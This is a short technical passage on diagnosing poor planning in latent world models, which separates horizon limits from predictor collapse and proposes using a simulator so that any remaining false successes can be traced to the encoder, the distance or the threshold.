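Poor planning in the last check can have causes other than collapse. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) shows that planning can fail even with a perfect predictor if the goal lies beyond the planning horizon. The trial should therefore include goals within that horizon. If a simulator is available, it can replace the learned predictor. Any remaining false successes must then come from the encoder, the distance or the threshold.
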